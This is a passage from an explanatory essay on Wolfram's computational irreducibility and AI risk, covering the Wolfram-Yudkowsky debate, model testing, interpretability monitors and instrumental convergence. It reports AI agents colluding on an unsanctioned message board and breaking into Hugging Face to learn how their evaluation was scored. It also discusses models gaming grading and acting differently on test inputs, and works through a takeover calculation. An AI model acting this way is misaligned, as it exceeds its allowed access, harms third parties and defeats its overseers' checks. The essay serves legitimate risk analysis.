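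$$C(A^{Tt}(a)) = B^t(C(a))$$

for every starting row *a* and every number of steps *t*. In words, running the original for *T* × *t* steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and running the new rule for *t* steps.

Rule 146, for example, looks random in detail. But if each group of three cells is replaced with one cell that is black only if all three are black, the new cells follow rule 128. Under that rule, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so large black regions shrink steadily from the edges. The new cells follow rule 128 because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine, which make up three all-black groups.

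Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simplified version for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetrical variants, such as mirror images. The researchers don't know whether more computing power would have been enough to simplify these 16 or whether there is a deeper obstacle.

The count of 240 makes irreducible systems seem more predictable than they are. Many of the 256 rules are simple to start with, and a simplified version can itself be complicated. Rule 110 was the only one Israeli and Goldenfeld considered proven irreducible. Its predictable version tracks the sequence 01010, which rule 110 never produces, so the only prediction is that the sequence will not appear after the first row. Rule 146 has a more useful simplification, but nobody has proved that the rule is irreducible.

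An irreducible system can have predictable large-scale behaviour, but the paper doesn't show that the predictable part is usually something people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for any simplification that worked, but an AI developer has to start from a particular question, such as whether a model will leak a password, and there may be no shortcut to answering it. Some harm also depends on small details. For example, one wrong character in a command can delete the wrong files.

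Judging from his essays, Wolfram would probably reply that these simplified descriptions are pockets of reducibility, and he thinks every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them. He says directly that people will observe only aggregate features of AIs, and that the overall laws of AI behaviour may resemble those of physics or psychology. But he adds that people have had a long time to adapt to nature, and that they should expect more unpredictability from AIs until they find similar pockets there. Having infinitely many pockets is not very reassuring in itself, because a pocket can be as minor as the absence of the pattern 01010. Wolfram and his critics can agree that some coarse predictions are possible and still disagree about whether these cover the dangerous behaviour.

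### Testing instead of proof

Testing every input is hopeless even for very short prompts. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible ten-token inputs is

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}.$$

At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe.

Estimating how often the model fails is much easier. If it fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

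A failure rate of up to 0.1% may not be good enough for a widely used system, since it could mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people happily use phones without proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war. They say it isn't obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

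The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A tester who tries only numbers up to 62 on Wolfram's faulty adding machine will never find the error at 63. Random testing would almost certainly miss a failure that depends on one exact ten-token phrase, but an attacker who knew the phrase could trigger it every time. Wolfram adds that a program might be sophisticated enough to detect a pattern in the test inputs and behave differently on them.

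Testing can still show that one model misbehaves less often than another under the same conditions. Wolfram argues that people must give up capability to get a guarantee about a model's behavior, which is compatible with a newer model being both more capable and better behaved.

### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, so it could give developers evidence that testing doesn't. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components people can interpret. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team has moved over the past year towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

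This fits Wolfram's view that trained networks rarely have mechanisms people can understand, and Lindsey says that a complete account has proved difficult. But it is weak evidence for irreducibility, because a network with billions of weights would be hard to explain in full even if it did nothing irreducible. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. Anthropic needs to investigate cases where its models have misbehaved, and newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may catch less by reading what the models write.

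Partial explanations are proving more useful. Anthropic's researchers have made progress in translating a network's internal activity into text. The company uses such tools in monitors for deployed models, though the researchers don't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Irreducibility is less of an obstacle to monitoring than to prediction, because a monitor checks the model as it runs, without needing to predict its behaviour. But the monitor still has to detect bad behaviour early enough for someone to stop it.

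## Why Wolfram worries less than many about AI catastrophe, and the replies

Wolfram is relaxed about AI only compared with people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who argues that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. The two debated for more than four hours in November 2024. According to the description of Machine Learning Street Talk's episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears.

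It is unconfirmed whether Wolfram has discussed AI catastrophe on Theories of Everything. He gave his reasons for worrying less than many in that debate, in his March 2023 essay on whether AIs will end human history, and in interviews on other podcasts.

### The risks he grants

Wolfram doesn't rule out extinction in the essay. He writes that nature could wipe people out too, but that AIs are new, "so maybe they'll be different". He sees a danger in today's tendency to centralise AI, because a few dominant systems may be less stable than many that balance each other. He also thinks AIs that learn from people may inherit a "drive to win", perhaps against people, and he hopes a written constitution for AIs would counteract it.

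Wolfram expects people to hand over large decisions, possibly including the conduct of a war, once AIs seem to do better than humans. Tests could support that impression but couldn't show how an AI would act in a situation nobody had seen before. He adds that nobody can prove a human leader won't do something crazy either, though people take some comfort in knowing that the leader would share the consequences.

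Wolfram describes a more everyday risk in *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 19 2026 Transcript* (2026). He says people get into "a fair amount of trouble" when an AI writes 300 lines of code for them and they understand none of it, even after asking the AI to explain. His remedy is his own company's language, which he says is high-level enough for people to read. Running code they don't understand, in any language, is more dangerous when the code has access to important files or accounts.

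### Is there a limit to intelligence?

Many people fear that an AI will improve itself until it dominates everything else. Wolfram calls such an AI an "apex intelligence" and argues that irreducibility makes it impossible. His example is that for any number of steps someone names, there is a Turing machine that runs for longer and still stops, such as one that counts to the next number. He thinks the same holds for any achievement, so no system can be best at everything. He expects an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner.

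Wolfram's argument doesn't limit how far an AI could surpass people, just as a million is much larger than ten even though there is no largest whole number. The better system it implies exists only as a possible program. Someone would have to find it and build it, and an AI that was already dominant might stop them. Wolfram says the ecosystem may be only the final outcome, and the shorter term could be different.

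His Principle of Computational Equivalence leaves the same gap, because it is about what systems can compute, not how fast. A person with enough paper can carry out any computation a chip can. But at one step a second, the person would need about 32 years to do what a chip running a billion steps a second does in one second.

In the debate, Wolfram also said he had never really believed in a general index of intelligence, since he is good at some things and "pretty dumb" at others. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, a critical post that quotes him from an AI-generated transcript, points out that he accepts that one person can outperform another at a particular task. A commenter there makes the more useful objection that an AI needs only some dangerous capabilities to be a threat, and could be very good at breaking into computers even if it wrote terrible poetry.

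An ecosystem of AIs might not protect people either. Many species share a forest without any one winning, but some still die out. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz weighs the risks of one dominant AI against those of many competing ones, and the title suggests neither is safe.

Wolfram returned to the limits of minds in his May 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*. He discussed it with the physicist Brian Keating in *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?*, an episode of Into the Impossible. He said people live in "a kind of prison" because they care about what human minds can handle, and much of what is computationally possible lies beyond that. Keating summarised Wolfram as saying that even superintelligent AIs may hit hard computational limits.

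Irreducibility does imply such limits, but a limit on all minds may be far above the human level. The speed of light, for example, limits both pedestrians and spacecraft, but spacecraft are still much faster. If human minds are as confined as Wolfram says, an AI might also find strategies that people couldn't recognise.

### The comparison with nature

Wolfram expects a future "civilization of AIs" to resemble the weather, which he describes as an irreducible computation. People have always lived with the weather, though they can neither fully predict nor control it. The AIs would bring surprises, such as their equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age, and people would have to organise their civilisation so that these didn't fundamentally matter. According to New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), he said in the debate that he was long used to computers smarter than he is,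 and that he regards the universe as smarter too.

An engineer can design a house to withstand storms without forecasting every gust, but this relies on storms not adapting to the design. An AI whose aims conflicted with people's might look for a way round their defences.

Wolfram grants that people have had far less time to adapt to AI. He also says nature seems to be in a kind of equilibrium, "extraterrestrial 'accidents' aside".

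Yudkowsky compares AI to that sort of accident. MIRI (2025) reports that he dislikes the phrase "AI risk", because nobody would talk of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. An asteroid has no intentions, so his comparison illustrates that something can be deadly without wanting anything. But it also assumes that the asteroid is on course to hit, which is what he and Wolfram disagree about.

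### Where an AI's goals would come from

Wolfram's best argument is that computation doesn't by itself produce goals. A program follows its rules, as rule 30 does when it generates its pattern without trying to achieve anything. People got their goals from biological evolution and culture. An AI running on a computer has no such history, so in his view its goals must come from outside. If he is right, an AI could become far more capable without becoming ambitious.

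Chess shows why that may not be enough. However surprising a strong program's moves are, it is easy to predict that the program will beat a person. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With an 800-point advantage, the expected score is about 0.99. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the program "wants" to win. In Wolfram's terms, the result is a pocket of reducibility in a game whose moves may be irreducible. Being unable to foresee what an AI will do is therefore no reason to think it will fail to get its way.

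As Wolfram says, a chess program's goal comes from outside, because people chose it. With a language model, though, developers choose what to reward, and training keeps whatever internal mechanism earns the reward. If a mechanism that pursues some other aim also scores well, training can strengthen it. Wolfram's own comparison of training to building a wall from found rocks makes this plausible.

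Wolfram and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about unintended AI behaviour. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account, Wolfram considered how small accidental quirks of machine learning could lead to unwanted behaviour later. He came to think that an AI will probably have at least one subgoal that nobody intended.

They still disagreed about whether such a goal would be deadly. According to the listener, Wolfram compared possible goals to mollusc shells, which come in every possible shape, each of which ends up with some role in its environment. On this view, an arbitrary goal would usually be strange but harmless.

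Yudkowsky's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. He discusses it in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). An AI with almost any large project could use more computers, whereas a mollusc gains nothing from having the only shell on the beach.

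The listener thinks AI will probably kill everyone but still couldn't see why nearly every goal would lead an AI to do that. The example was an AI tasked with copying a strawberry cell by cell. A commenter answered that this would take decades of research, which a nuclear war could interrupt. Taking over the world would be the better plan if it made success more certain than leaving people in charge.

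Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI has a 90% chance of finishing the strawberry if it leaves people alone and 99% after a successful takeover, and that a failed takeover would end the project. Takeover is the better plan only if its probability of success, *q*, satisfies 0.99*q* > 0.90, so *q* must be above about 91%. The argument therefore requires an AI that is very powerful and cares more about raising its chances from 90% to 99% than about anything the takeover would destroy. A weaker AI with the same goal would leave people alone, so its good behaviour would be little evidence that a stronger one would behave well.

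### The Hugging Face break-in

Much better evidence about unintended aims has appeared since the debate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing answer keys.

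OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents did so while pursuing something related to their task, which is the kind of unintended subgoal Wolfram and Yudkowsky had discussed. Gaining access to someone else's computers as a step towards an ordinary aim also fits instrumental convergence. Describing the agents as trying to find out how they would be scored explains what they did far better than a list of the computations involved, even if, as Wolfram might say, they were only following their rules.

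The incident also weakens the hope that many AIs will keep each other in check, since hundreds of AIs cooperated in it. It is weaker evidence about AIs from rival developers, because all the AIs involved came from one company.

The break-in makes one step in Yudkowsky's argument more plausible, that training can produce agents that pursue unintended aims through harmful means. It doesn't show that most such aims would lead a more powerful AI to kill everyone. Wanting to know how a test is scored is very different from wanting to remove people from power, and an aim that arises within one evaluation may not last beyond it. Breaking into a company is also much easier than defeating every government that would respond.

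### Who decides what to pursue

Wolfram also expects people to keep deciding what is worth doing. There are infinitely many directions in which to explore what is computationally possible, and no AI can take them all. Something has to choose between them, and he says no calculation can give the right answer. People can choose based on their own history and what they care about.

But people need not be the ones who make the choice. In the essay, Wolfram writes that "something—or someone" will have to choose, and that people get to define what happens "if we humans are involved". He even imagines brain implants turning people into "puppets of the AI". His reassurance therefore depends on people staying in control, and Yudkowsky thinks they may not.

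Yudkowsky and Wolfram also disagreed about values in their debate. Yudkowsky said that the universe gets a little darker whenever someone is shot or dies of old age. Wolfram replied, "Viscerally, I agree with you. Scientifically, I have a bit of a hard time." He said that ethics isn't a science, and that he could imagine people who think the planet matters more than humans.

Several listeners thought Wolfram and Yudkowsky were talking past each other here. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* reports the impression that Yudkowsky wanted Wolfram to accept that everyone dying would be bad, so that they could discuss whether it would happen. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky complaining that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire first.

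The listeners have a point, because the chance that AI will kill everyone doesn't depend on whether ethics is objective. But some of Wolfram's questions did matter to what counts as a catastrophe. He asked how Yudkowsky would feel if a person's thread of consciousness gradually moved from the brain into an AI, which then carried on after the brain failed. People who agree on every forecast could still disagree about whether a future full of such minds would be a disaster.

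In the listener's account, the first hour was frustrating but the conversation improved during the second. New Savanna calls much of the earlier discussion tangential and says the two found common ground only in the fourth hour. It also says they talked past each other less than expected, and worked hard to understand each other whenever they did.

### Can anyone forecast a catastrophe?

Wolfram is also suspicious of simple stories about how AI will end the world. According to an automatic summary by Summify, one of the main points of his May 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (#376) was that concerns about existential risk often oversimplify a complex and computationally irreducible reality.

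The argument has some force against a detailed prediction. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 33% chance. But there may be several routes to disaster. If there were five independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happened would be 67%. Irreducibility is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including optimistic ones, but it doesn't show which calculation is closer to the truth.

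Near the end of the debate, by the listener's account, Wolfram told Yudkowsky to firm up his back-of-the-envelope calculations because the two didn't share intuitions. That was a reasonable request, but people have to make decisions about AI before anyone has reliable numbers, and some experts' judgements are now very pessimistic. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*).

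Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face break-in fits this concern, since the agents were apparently trying to find out how they would be scored. But the break-in can't confirm his three-year estimate, which is a judgement about how quickly capabilities and safeguards will develop. A takeover would not necessarily mean extinction, though a permanent one would still be an existential catastrophe.

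Wolfram's emphasis has shifted since 2023, but his overall position seems to have changed little. In October 2025 he treated it as an open question how far neural networks, which he likens to a "wild animal", can get. In February 2026 he spoke to Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj. Emerj (2026) says they discussed the limits of predictability, governance and control as businesses come to depend on AI, and why coarse goals often work better in machine learning than rigid designs. Such goals may well be effective, but they also leave an AI free to meet them in ways nobody wanted.

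One commenter on the debate had estimated a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious frontier AI research within 18 months, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic. The 18 months ended in May 2026, the month of his livestream about AI-written code. That summer Wolfram's publishing company reissued the 2023 essay as an ebook, and in the description, defining the goals is still people's job.
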